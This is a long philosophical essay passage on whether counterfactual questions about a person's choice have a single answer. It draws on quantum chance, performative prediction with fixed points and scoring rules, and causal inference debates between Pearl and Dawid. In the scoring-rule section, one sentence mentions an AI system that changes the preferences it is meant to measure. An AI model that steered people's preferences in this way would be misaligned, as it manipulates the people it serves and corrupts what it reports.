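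Sometimes the facts about yesterday settle how the cat would have come in. If the window was shut, the colleague was at lunch and the cat was on the landing by the open door, then a very small miracle would have been enough for it to walk in, and any other entrance would have required a greater departure from what happened. On Lewis's ranking, the first row then gets all the weight, and the probability is 0.9. But if the cat was on a ledge halfway between an open window and an open door, the two entrances may tie, and Lewis gives no weights for ties.

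The weights could also come from how cats have entered the office before. Those visits are facts too, but the proportions may vary with the season or the tenant next door, and someone has to decide which visits to count.

Physical chances might give a better answer. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that whenever people successfully use probabilities to describe physical randomness, the randomness comes from quantum fluctuations. If so, the state of the building at five to three could determine a chance for each entrance, given that a cat comes in at three. The state at noon, when the cat was asleep across the road, might determine different chances, so the questioner has to say which time to start from.

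Albrecht and Phillips also describe a case in which the physical state doesn't supply the weights. Imagine two small quantum systems, A and B, each of which gives the result 1 or 2 when someone measures it. The quantum state gives the probability of getting 1 from A and the probability of getting 1 from B. It gives no probability of getting 1 if nobody has said which system they will measure. To get one, a physicist has to bring in two extra weights, p for A and q for B:

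P(1) = p × P(1 from A) + q × P(1 from B)

They are interested in theories in which the universe contains many identical copies of an observer, who cannot tell which copy she is. But the sum has the same form as the one for the cat, and the comparison shows that the weights could mean two things. Physics may supply them if they are the chances that the cat would have used the door or the window, but the state of the office won't help if they express uncertainty about which entrance the speaker had in mind. A physicist in the laboratory can solve the problem by labelling the systems, and the questioner can solve it by mentioning the window.

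The weights might instead come from the way people think. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* proposes starting with a rule that gives the probability that a person's mind will represent each physical state in a certain way, such as "a cat has come in". One could then reverse the rule, using prior probabilities for the physical states, to find how likely each state is given that description. But the rule would probably depend on many accidents of how the human brain evolved and what it has learned. The weights would then be facts about the world, but some would be facts about the person asking. A neighbour whose cats always come through windows might use the same words to ask a slightly different question.

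None of this matters if every reasonable weighting gives the same result. If she would stroke the cat however it got in, the questioner doesn't need to specify the route.

### Does the brain leave more than one act open?

Now suppose the questioner has somehow picked out one exact state. The woman may still have more than one possible future if the processes in her brain involve chance.

People and animals behave differently from trial to trial, even in the most tightly controlled experiments. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* lists three possible contributors: unobserved changes in the nervous system, chaotic activity in networks of deterministic neurons, and noise in the cells themselves. Only the last suggests chance. Neuroscientists often call all variation between trials "noise", but *Identification of interacting neural populations* points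 out that the label may mean only that they don't understand the variation or don't need to. For example, a tiny difference in where someone's eyes are pointing may change how their visual neurons respond.

A better test for chance would be to return a brain to exactly the same state and let it run again. Nobody can do that with a person, but Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did it with a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex. The model has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice, using different random numbers for the cellular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference in voltage between the two runs was more than half that between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, almost no trace of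 the shared starting point was left.

Most of the effect came from unreliable synapses, which often fail to release the chemical that would pass a signal on. In one type of connection, the chance of release is about 50 per cent in slices of tissue and perhaps 10 per cent in a living brain. Nolte and colleagues then switched off the randomness and added a single extra spike, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron sends a signal. The network diverged again, though more slowly, so it was chaotic even without randomness.

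Countless equally small miracles would send a cat through a door, and each would put slightly different light and sound into the woman's eyes and ears. If her cortex works like the model, each will soon put her brain in a different detailed state. Under determinism, each of these states leads to one act, but the question of what she would do if a cat strolled in at three has a single act as its answer only if all the states lead to the same one.

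They may often do so, because different patterns of voltage don't have to produce different behaviour. In the model, each neuron's spike count varied much less than the speed of divergence might suggest. Even weak sensory input made the network briefly more reliable. When Nolte and colleagues fed in signals that researchers had recorded while moving real animals' whiskers, a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. Real neurons can be very reliable too. According to *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, a single neuron given the same fluctuating current repeatedly responds with a precision of a millisecond or better, and deterministic models can predict its responses accurately. Noise at different synapses is largely independent, so much of it may average out when a neuron combines signals from many of them. The sight of a cat in the doorway is also sensory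 input, and the woman's response to it is quite possibly much steadier than the activity of her individual neurons.

The model can't show whether cellular noise is a matter of chance, because its noise came from a computer's random number generator. Albrecht and Phillips address this directly by estimating how quickly quantum uncertainty grows when particles collide. They treat molecules as tiny billiard balls whose positions and speeds are slightly uncertain. If the uncertainty about how two balls will meet is Δb at first, then after n collisions it is

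Δbₙ = Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ

where r is the radius of a ball and l is the average distance it travels between collisions. Once Δbₙ is as large as r, it is uncertain which ball will be hit next. For real billiard balls this takes about 8 collisions, and for bumper cars about 25. For water at body temperature it takes less than one. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the random movement of molecules in water, including the water around neurons, is quantum in origin.

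Albrecht and Phillips trace the effect as far as the toss of a coin. Jostling molecules change how many channels are open in a neuron's membrane, which makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond. At typical tossing speeds, that is enough to add or remove about half a turn, which can change heads to tails. Machines that control the start of a toss precisely can get the same result every time, which fits the idea that the randomness comes from the hand. Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument and admit that they left out significant factors.

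A coin toss is unusually sensitive to timing, however. If the woman reaches for the cat a millisecond late, she still strokes it. Quantum events could plausibly change what she does if she is almost equally inclined to stroke the cat or type, because a small difference may be enough to decide it. They could also matter if the story begins well before three, since small differences would have hours to grow. It is much harder to see how they could stop a devoted cat lover from greeting her own cat. None of this requires the brain to be a quantum computer, which is a separate and far more speculative idea.

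Even if quantum events do reach her behaviour, it doesn't follow that the laws are chancy. The basic equation of quantum mechanics is deterministic, and physicists disagree about what happens when somebody makes a measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main options, which have quite different consequences for the cat:

- If measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" at random, the complete state before three may give only a chance that she strokes the cat.
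- On David Bohm's theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and the positions together with the quantum state determine what happens next. The complete state with the cat in it then gives a single act.
- On the many-worlds interpretation, the collapse never happens and the quantum state develops deterministically. But if a quantum event could tip her either way, the later state contains branches in which she strokes the cat and branches in which she types.

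Even if the physical state of the world determines a single future, that doesn't guarantee that a person does only one thing. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is one physical future, but "she strokes it" is true in only some of its branches.

Experiments may never decide between these views. Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics under certain conditions, although nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to all of modern particle physics. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued more generally that some processes fit a deterministic description and a random one equally well, no matter how many observations are made. Others disagree, because a process that looks random in coarse measurements may look orderly in finer ones.

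### A chance as the correct answer

If chance does leave two acts open, someone who believes in a single correct answer can still say that the correct answer is the chance of each act, as even Hájek allows. Given a system's quantum state, standard quantum mechanics gives an exact probability for every result of every possible measurement. "She would have had a 0.7 chance of stroking it" could therefore be as determinate as the half-life of radium.

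Whether a deterministic world has such chances depends on what laws are. If laws make things happen, deterministic laws allow no chances except 0 and 1. But some philosophers follow David Hume and think that laws are the best summary of the patterns in everything that happens. On their view, the summary can include both deterministic and statistical laws, just as a good account of coin tossing includes Newton's laws and the fact that half of all tosses land heads. The woman could then have a real 0.7 chance of stroking the cat even if the exact physical state allowed only one action.

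A chance also depends on the time. It might be 0.7 when the cat's nose appears round the door and 0.95 a second later, when she has turned her chair and put her hand out. Both figures would be correct, so a fully specified question has to include the time.

Another objection is that some uncertainty may have no exact probability. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, distinguishes ordinary probability from Knightian uncertainty, which people have no agreed way to quantify. For example, almost everyone would give a 50 per cent chance that the last digit of a stock index will be even in three weeks, but whether humans will contact aliens within 500 years is a case of Knightian uncertainty. Such uncertainty can be represented by a range of probabilities. If a questioner accepted both sets of weights in the table and every mixture of the two, the answer about the cat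 would be "between 0.50 and 0.68", with no reason to favour any figure inside the range.

Aaronson thinks physics has only one source of Knightian uncertainty that could be both fundamental and relevant to human choices, namely the microscopic quantum details of how the universe, or our part of it, began. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, so a predictor may be unable to learn those details without disturbing them. He claims only that current physics and neuroscience can't rule out that the details affect people's choices. If they do, nobody may ever be able to calculate the woman's chance of stroking a cat that comes in tomorrow. There could still be an exact chance, because the details themselves could be definite.

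The cat that didn't come yesterday is a harder case because yesterday's actual quantum state, though definite, had no cat in the doorway. Someone has to choose a different state, and any description a person could give will fit a vast number of them, perhaps with slightly different chances of her stroking the cat. The best answer may then be a narrow range, such as 0.69 to 0.71. Both 0.2 and "she would definitely have stroked it" would still be wrong. If she is allergic to cats and has never touched one, the whole range may be too close to zero to be worth mentioning.

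## Does an answer still exist when the person hears the prediction?

So far nobody has told the woman what they expect her to do. Suppose her neighbour tells her that his cat is on the stairs and that she is going to stroke it, then leaves. When the cat arrives, she may feel that she ought to do what he predicted, or she may keep typing just to prove him wrong.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the outcome more likely. It needn't bring the outcome about, as *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, points out. A forecast is self-defeating if announcing it makes the outcome less likely, for example when a candidate looks so certain to win that supporters don't bother to vote.

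### When is an announcement correct?

Let p be the probability of stroking the cat that the neighbour announces, and let her response function f(p) give the probability that she strokes it after hearing him. His announcement is correct only if f(p) = p. Such a value of p is a fixed point of f.

Suppose the neighbour can say only "you will" or "you won't", and the woman always does the opposite. Then f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so whatever he says is wrong. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), calls such a person "contrapredictive" and works out how much she must enjoy proving a forecaster wrong. Say that stroking the cat is worth 8 to her, typing is worth 5, and defying a forecast adds a bonus. If she hears "you will stroke the cat", she will prefer typing only when the bonus is more than 3, the difference between 8 and 5. With a bonus of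 2, she would stroke the cat whatever he said, and "you will" would be correct.

The neighbour has more predictions to choose from if he can announce a probability. Suppose that the higher the probability he announces, the less likely she is to do what he predicts, so that after he announces p, the actual probability is f(p) = 1 − p. If he announces 0.7, the actual probability is 0.3, and if he announces 0.2, it is 0.8. The only correct announcement is 0.5, because that is the only solution of p = 1 − p.

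Now suppose she is suggestible and tends to overdo it, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. An announcement of 0.7 leads to a probability of 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.343 = 0.784, and an announcement of 0.3 leads to 0.216. Setting f(p) equal to p and rearranging gives

p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0

so 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. The neighbour could tell her that she is certain to stroke the cat or that she is certain not to, and he would be right either way.

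A correct announcement may also differ from the correct forecast of what she would do if she heard nothing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for cases in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less predictable. If q is her probability of stroking the cat when nobody tells her anything, then

f(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)q, where s = 4(p − 0.5)²

and s measures how close the announcement is to certainty. Suppose q is 0.9. If the neighbour announces 0.9, s is 0.64 and her probability drops to about 0.64. The announcement that comes out right is about 0.78.

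### Why a smooth response guarantees a correct announcement

If f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, at least one announcement is correct. At p = 0, the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative, because f(0) is at least 0. At p = 1, it cannot be positive, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this by drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right side. The line must touch the diagonal unless you leave the square or lift the pencil.

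Economists used the theorem to answer Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast invalidates itself because people act on it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon, in the same year, studied elections in which voters flock to the likely winner or rally to the likely loser. All three concluded that a correct public prediction is possible if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

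Critics replied that continuity is often missing. Scriven noted that some of a candidate's supporters may desert him once a forecast puts him above 50 per cent, so f jumps there and there may be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

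The woman could easily respond with a jump too. She might stroke the cat if the neighbour's figure is below 0.5 and type if it is 0.5 or more, which would make any figure he announces wrong. A contrary person would also need a jump to defeat every forecast of her long-run behaviour. Scriven thought she could do this just as easily by doing something (100 − r) per cent of the time whenever a forecaster says she will do it r per cent of the time, but that is the rule f(p) = 1 − p again, and under it a forecast of 50 per cent is correct.

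The theorem is also less useful for one person than for a crowd. A price or a share of the vote can shift slightly when the forecast does, but a single person either strokes the cat or doesn't. If the laws of nature and her exact state determine what she does after each announcement, f(p) is always 0 or 1, so it can be continuous only if she does the same thing whatever she hears. The smooth curves above describe her on a particular afternoon only if her choice involves real chance. Otherwise they can only describe how often she would stroke the cat over many visits.

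### MacKay's argument that no forecast binds her

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that nobody could give a person an infallible prediction of her own choice, even if her brain were completely deterministic. He imagined someone about to choose between porridge and prunes, and a super-observer who knows every detail of her brain. The observer writes a note predicting her choice and shows it to her. But reading the note changes her brain, so she is no longer in the state he based the prediction on. If he revises the note to allow for its effect on her, he must then allow for the effect of the revision, and so on forever. MacKay credited the basic logical point to Karl Popper.

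MacKay used this as a test of which actions are voluntary. Showing someone a written prediction of their sneeze makes no difference once the sneeze is far enough along, but a prediction that a woman will choose porridge is "merely an invitation to choose how to act". MacKay accepted that if her brain were deterministic, an observer could predict her choice correctly as long as he didn't tell her the prediction.

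A correct note can exist despite the endless regress of corrections. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.7 and keeps correcting himself alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, but he can find the correct value, 0.5, by solving p = 1 − p. With the suggestible woman, step-by-step correction does work. Corrections starting at 0.6 go to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 and approach 1, which is a correct announcement. The observer needs a note that would be true of her after she had read it, and whether one exists depends on how she responds.

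MacKay's argument is stronger as a claim about what the suggestible woman is obliged to believe. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he says that a person is obliged to assent unconditionally to a claim if accepting the data and theory behind it commits her to it, whether she likes it or not. Astronomers' dates for future eclipses meet this condition, since nobody's beliefs affect the moon. A forecast of the woman's behaviour is different because whichever prediction she hears, "You will certainly stroke it" or "you certainly won't", will come true. Before she hears either, the evidence about her gives her no reason to believe one rather than the other.

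But this doesn't cover every voluntary act. A devoted cat lover who hears that she will stroke her own cat will probably laugh and stroke it, and she would have done the same if she had doubted the forecast. MacKay would answer that she has the power to defy it. Perhaps she has, but if it is certain that she won't use it, anyone who disbelieves the forecast, including her, is mistaken.

MacKay also held that some of these statements have one truth-value for the person and another for onlookers. That seems unnecessary, because "She will choose porridge if nobody shows her a prediction" can be true for everyone, and showing her a prediction creates a different situation. Scriven agreed with much of MacKay's argument but saw no need to deny that there is a single true account.

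Scriven's own argument works even if nobody announces the prediction. Suppose the woman wants to defeat the neighbour's forecast, knows all the information he is using, and has time to work out what it implies about her. If it implied that she would stroke the cat, she would type instead, and vice versa. So it implies either something false or nothing at all about which she will do. Scriven considered the objection that a third person could watch both of them and predict everything. That works only if she doesn't know what the third person knows, or doesn't mind proving him right. Even a well-informed contrarian can be sure of defeating at most one fewer forecaster than she has options. With only two options, if one forecaster expects her to stroke the cat and another expects her to type, one of them will be right.

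He concluded that determinism doesn't make everything predictable, even in principle. If the world is deterministic, there is still an answer about what she will do, because the world's complete state implies one act. She therefore can't both know that state and work out what it implies in time to do the opposite. The argument limits only what a person can find out about herself before she acts.

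Scriven noted that a computer could easily be programmed to be just as contrary as a person, so the problem doesn't reveal anything special about human beings. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines such a machine connected to a predictor that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe and has to reveal its forecast. The predictor could know that its announcement would turn out false and still have no true one to make. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that puzzles of this kind have no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

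### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up, even if none of them is trying to prove the prediction wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the economics of the 1950s dealt with one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a modern system makes separate predictions about individuals, each of which may affect the person it is about.

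Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always learn to predict individual outcomes in a way that is right on average, even if a small change in the forecast sharply changes how people respond. The forecaster may choose its announcements partly at random. During training, it treats each outcome as if an opponent chose it after hearing the forecast, and known algorithms can keep the accumulated error small even then. The finished forecaster picks at random one of the rules used during training. The remaining error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases cut it to about a tenth.

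This is consistent with the example of the woman who types whenever she hears 0.5 or more. Suppose the neighbour tosses a coin each day to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.51. She strokes the cat every time she hears 0.49 and never when she hears 0.51. Over the year his forecasts average 0.5, and she strokes the cat on about half the days. His forecasts would pass any check that treats 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same, as the checks in Perdomo's worked cases do. A check of only the days when he said 0.49 would show that she stroked the cat on all of them. So the neighbour can have the good long-run record described by the theorem even though there is no correct figure for him to announce tomorrow.

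Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and explain none of the variation in them. For example, if the suggestible woman's neighbour always announces 0.5, he is correct every time, but his forecast is no more informative than a coin toss. If he always announced 1, he would be just as correct, and he would know exactly what she was going to do because his announcement would have persuaded her to do it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

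A forecaster may even gain by announcing something false. Researchers often reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strict proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one announcement is correct but a different one scores better. For example, suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if she strokes the cat and 0 if she doesn't. The only correct announcement is 0.6, and its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the neighbour claims to be certain that she will stroke the cat, her probability of doing so rises to 0.8 and his expected penalty falls to 0.20. An AI system that changes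 the preferences it is supposed to measure raises a similar problem.

### One answer for each announcement

Most of the puzzle disappears once the question specifies what the woman has heard. Suppose she would stroke the cat if she heard no prediction, but always acts against any prediction she hears.

| What she hears | What she does | Is the announcement correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strokes the cat | – |
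| "You will stroke it" | Goes on typing | No |
| "You won't stroke it" | Strokes the cat | No |

Every row has a single answer, and this would still be true if the entries were probabilities. Her policy covers all three rows because what the neighbour said is part of the situation. But the question of which of his two announcements would come true has no answer. When people ask what she would do if a cat came in, they usually mean the first row, and a forecaster who keeps quiet can get that right.

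A question about what someone would do after hearing a prediction may have no single answer if it doesn't specify the prediction. What the suggestible woman would do after hearing a correct forecast depends on which of the three she hears, much as it depended earlier on how the cat got in. The woman in the table could not hear a correct forecast, so the same question about her assumes something impossible. On Lewis's definition, "she would stroke it" and "she would type" would then both be true, so the definition doesn't give a single answer.

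*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies a similar solution to public health. In its simplified example, the government imposes social distancing whenever the announced probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always keeps cases low. No single probability is correct. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, because both statements stay true whatever the government does in response.

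The neighbour can't copy this exactly, because the woman's reaction is what he wants to predict, whereas the government's reaction is separate from the number of cases. A forecast conditional on her reaction would be uninformative, like "if you stroke the cat, you will stroke it". He has to make his forecasts conditional on what he says to her, as in the table, and keep the table to himself. If he shows it to her, she will be in a situation that none of its rows describes. There is still something she would do after reading it, but if he adds a row predicting it, she may read that row too and do the opposite.

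## Can evidence show which answer is right?

Suppose nobody has told the woman any prediction, and there is a correct answer about what she would have done if a cat had come in at three o'clock yesterday. Finding that answer requires evidence about something that never happened. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they ask whether a medicine cured a particular patient.

### One person at one moment shows one outcome

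The arithmetic is simpler if the question is just whether she stands up. Y₁ is what she would do at three if a cat came in, and Y₀ is what she would do if none did, with 1 for standing and 0 for staying seated. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The cat's effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits this model to the statistician Donald Rubin and describes the main obstacle to using it as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, so nobody can observe the effect. Yesterday no cat came and she stayed in her chair, which shows that Y₀ was 0 but leaves Y₁ unobserved. The notation assumes that Y₁ exists. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) explains that the standard version of the approach simply assumes that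 each individual has an outcome under every possible intervention.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. He would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. Careful work can make such an assumption plausible but never certain.

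The other way is to study many people and estimate an average effect. An experimenter could toss a coin in each of a thousand offices to decide whether to bring in a cat, then compare how many people stand up in the offices with a cat and in those without. The difference estimates the average effect, but Holland warns that this average may be irrelevant to any one person. If cats make some people stand and make an equal number stay seated, the average effect is zero even though they affect all of those people.

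### Pearl's three levels and three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association:** How often does she stand on afternoons when a cat gets in?
- **Intervention:** How often would she stand if an experimenter carried a cat in?
- **Counterfactual:** No cat came yesterday and she stayed seated. Would she have stood if one had come?

Observation alone often can't answer the question about intervention, as the propped-open door example showed. An experiment solves that problem, but it may still not answer the counterfactual question, which is about an afternoon whose outcome is already known.

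Pearl answers counterfactual questions with a structural causal model, a set of equations that says how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to infer the unobserved factors.
2. Change the cause, leaving those factors as they were.
3. Recompute the outcome.

People seem to reason in a similar way. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with animations in which ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. One group judged whether A caused B to go through the gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.96. When other participants judged causes, they often looked at the path B would have taken by itself. But the participants already had a good idea of how balls move,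 whereas nobody has the woman's equations, and two very different sets of equations may fit everything she does.

### Two models that fit every experiment

Let X be 1 if a cat comes in and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if she stands and 0 if she stays seated. U represents everything else that affects whether she stands. Each afternoon, U is equally likely to be 1 or 0, whether or not a cat comes in. For example, U could be 1 when she is restless and 0 when she is calm.

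**Model A: Y = U.** She gets up when she is restless and takes no notice of cats.

In **Model B**, Y = X xor U ("exclusive or"), so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. On restless afternoons she gets up unless a cat comes in and settles her, and on calm afternoons she stays put unless a cat comes in and disturbs her.

Suppose an experimenter brings in a cat on 500 afternoons and keeps cats out on another 500. Under model A, she stands on about 250 afternoons of each kind, because she is restless on half of them. Under model B, she also stands on about 250 of each, but only when calm if a cat is there and only when restless if not. The two models would fit equally well however many trials the experimenter ran. Watching cats wander in by themselves wouldn't distinguish the models either, as long as their visits were independent of U.

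Yesterday there was no cat and she stayed seated, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Under either model, U must have been 0, so she was calm. If X had been 1 with U still 0, Model A gives Y = 0, so she would have stayed seated. Model B gives Y = 1 xor 0 = 1, so she would have stood. The models predict the same results for every experiment on cats and standing, and even imply the same mood yesterday, but they give opposite answers to the question, so this kind of evidence doesn't show which answer is right.

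### How far the data can narrow it down

Pearl (2000) points out in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* that when the cause and the outcome each have two values, the unobserved factors can combine in only four ways, however complicated they are. The table shows how often each combination occurs under the two models.

| What she would do that afternoon | Y₀ | Y₁ | Model A | Model B |
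|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay seated, cat or no cat | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stand only if a cat came | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stand only if no cat came | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stand, cat or no cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Let b be the probability that the cat is both necessary and sufficient for her standing, meaning that she would stand with a cat and stay seated without one. Let p be the probability that she stands when the experimenter brings in a cat, and q the probability that she stands when he keeps cats out. An experiment can estimate p and q but not b.

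It can still put limits on b. Whenever the cat is necessary and sufficient, she would stand with a cat, so b can't be more than p. She would also stay seated without one, so b can't be more than 1 − q. For the lower limit, let h be the probability that she would stand only if no cat came. The afternoons when she would stand either way count towards both p and q, so they cancel out and p − q = b − h. Since h can't be negative, b must be at least p − q. Together,

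max(0, p − q) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

When p and q are both 0.5, b can be anywhere from 0 (model A) to 0.5 (model B). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general rule, the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how often two things occur together when we know only how often each occurs.

Among afternoons like yesterday, when no cat came and she stayed seated, the probability that a cat would have made her stand is b/(1 − q). The experiment's results are consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

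Other results are much more informative. If she stands 90 per cent of the time with a cat and 10 per cent of the time without one, b is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability that she would have stood yesterday is at least 0.89. If she always stands when a cat comes in (p = 1), she would have stood yesterday too. The answer is hardest to find when she is equally likely to stand or not, whether or not there is a cat.

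The experimenter can also narrow the range by finding a sign of her mood before the cat arrives. Suppose she taps her foot on half of all afternoons. On afternoons when she does not tap, she stands 90 per cent of the time with a cat and 10 per cent without. On tapping afternoons the figures are reversed. Overall she stands half the time, with or without a cat, as before, but b is now between 0.8 and 0.9 on non-tapping afternoons and between 0 and 0.1 on tapping ones. Averaged over all afternoons, b is between 0.4 and 0.5, which rules out model A. If she had instead stood on 90 per cent of tapping afternoons and 10 per cent of the others, whether or not there was a cat, b would have been between 0 and 0.1, which would have ruled out model B. So the two models are indistinguishable only as long as nobody can detect anything about U in advance.

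Without such a sign, the experimenter has to make assumptions. A common one is monotonicity, which here means that a cat never keeps her in her chair when she would otherwise have got up. Then h = 0 and b = p − q. In the example b is 0, so only model A fits this assumption.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, as they would if she stood less often with cats than without. Pearl adds that comparing experiments with ordinary observations can also refute it. But model B violates monotonicity and still produces exactly the same experimental results as model A. To justify the assumption, the experimenter would need to know more about the woman or about cats. He may not find it very plausible, since a cat could sit on her lap and keep her from standing.

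A different assumption gives a third answer. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) objects that Pearl always adds enough unobserved factors to make the outcome certain, even when nothing in the world corresponds to them. Suppose the model already includes every real cause of her standing and still leaves a 0.5 chance that she stands. Then there is no hidden mood to infer, so her staying seated without a cat is no evidence about what she would have done with one. The probability that she would have stood is p, or 0.5.

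Y₀ and Y₁ are then independent, so each row of the table has a probability of 0.25, and b is p(1 − q) = 0.25. Beckers proves that this approach agrees with one that Galhotra and Halpern proposed in 2024. The approach gives a single answer from p and q only if the model has left nothing out, which Beckers accepts may be very hard to establish in practice. The same experiment therefore fits a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 that she would have stood yesterday, depending on what else is true of her.

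### Dawid's case against asking

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks researchers should mostly avoid questions like this. Dawid (2000) argued in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test the assumptions used to model them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposed a rule he called Jeffreys's law, under which two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. Models A and B break this rule.

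Dawid also objected that fixed potential outcomes are fatalistic because they treat each person as bound to respond in one particular way. The philosopher Hanti Lin presents this as an argument against conditional excluded middle, since in an indeterministic world there is no single result that an untreated patient would have had with the drug.

His alternative is to treat causal questions as decisions. Someone deciding whether to let a cat into the office needs to know p and q, and how much it matters if the woman gets up, but does not need to know b. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), he describes causal inference as "assisted decision-making". He accepted that counterfactuals are relevant when people want to know what caused something that has already happened, such as whether an aspirin cured a headache. But he thought some of the ambiguity in the answer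 might remain however much data there was.

Pearl replied that if the answer about the aspirin has no practical consequences, getting it wrong does no harm, and if it does have consequences, it will affect later decisions, whose success or failure will test it. But some decisions never get such a test. A court may have to decide whether a drug caused a patient's death, and its ruling may cost the manufacturer a fortune even though nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the ruling was right.

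His other reply is more convincing. A theory can use unobservable terms and still lead to testable conclusions, just as accountants use negative numbers although nobody has ever seen a negative quantity. James Robins and Sander Greenland argued in the same discussion that counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, are unavoidable in observational studies and in trials where some participants don't follow their assigned treatment. These are good reasons to use counterfactuals as tools, but they don't help to choose between models A and B.

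*A First Course in Causal Inference* reasonably argues that Dawid was wrong to call claims about Y₁ alone or Y₀ alone metaphysical, because data can refute them. For example, data can refute the claim that she would stand on 70 per cent of afternoons with a cat. The book agrees with him about claims on how Y₁ and Y₀ go together, which it says no data can refute. This is slightly too strong, since the experiment refutes any value of b above 0.5, but it is correct for values within the limits.

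The argument has since moved to medicine, where Pearl and others have proposed a new approach to personalised treatment. Dawid (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calls it "dangerously misguided". Suppose half of all patients survive a disease, with or without a certain drug. If model A is true, the drug does nothing. If model B is true, it saves the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have survived. Under both models, a doctor who knows nothing else about the next patient should expect a 50% chance of survival with or without the drug, so it doesn't matter for that decision which model is true.

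Which model is right does matter to a researcher deciding whether to look for a blood test that predicts how patients will respond. Under model B, a perfect test could save everyone, while under model A it would be useless. If the researcher found such a test, its value would show up in ordinary data, just as the woman's foot-tapping did. So two models can fit all the existing evidence and still have different implications for what researchers could discover.

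If the outcome is a matter of chance, with nothing further to discover, Dawid is right that there is no reason to prefer A or B. Beckers's answer of 0.5 is then the natural one, and it uses an independence assumption that Dawid has also suggested several times. But if her mood determines what she will do, one particular model is true of her, even if no experiment has yet shown which.

### Why a conditional forecast escapes the problem

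In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains that even philosophers rarely distinguish counterfactuals from hypotheticals. He calls reasoning about hypotheticals "hypothetical forecasting", which is much the same as making a conditional forecast.

Suppose it is morning and a cat may come in this afternoon. Models A and B both give a 0.5 chance that she will stand if it does. Nobody has yet seen what she does this afternoon, so there is nothing to infer U from, and the models' disagreement doesn't affect the forecast. If a cat comes, anyone in the room can see whether she stands. One afternoon can't confirm a probability of 0.5, but a long series can test it, provided she and her circumstances don't change too much.

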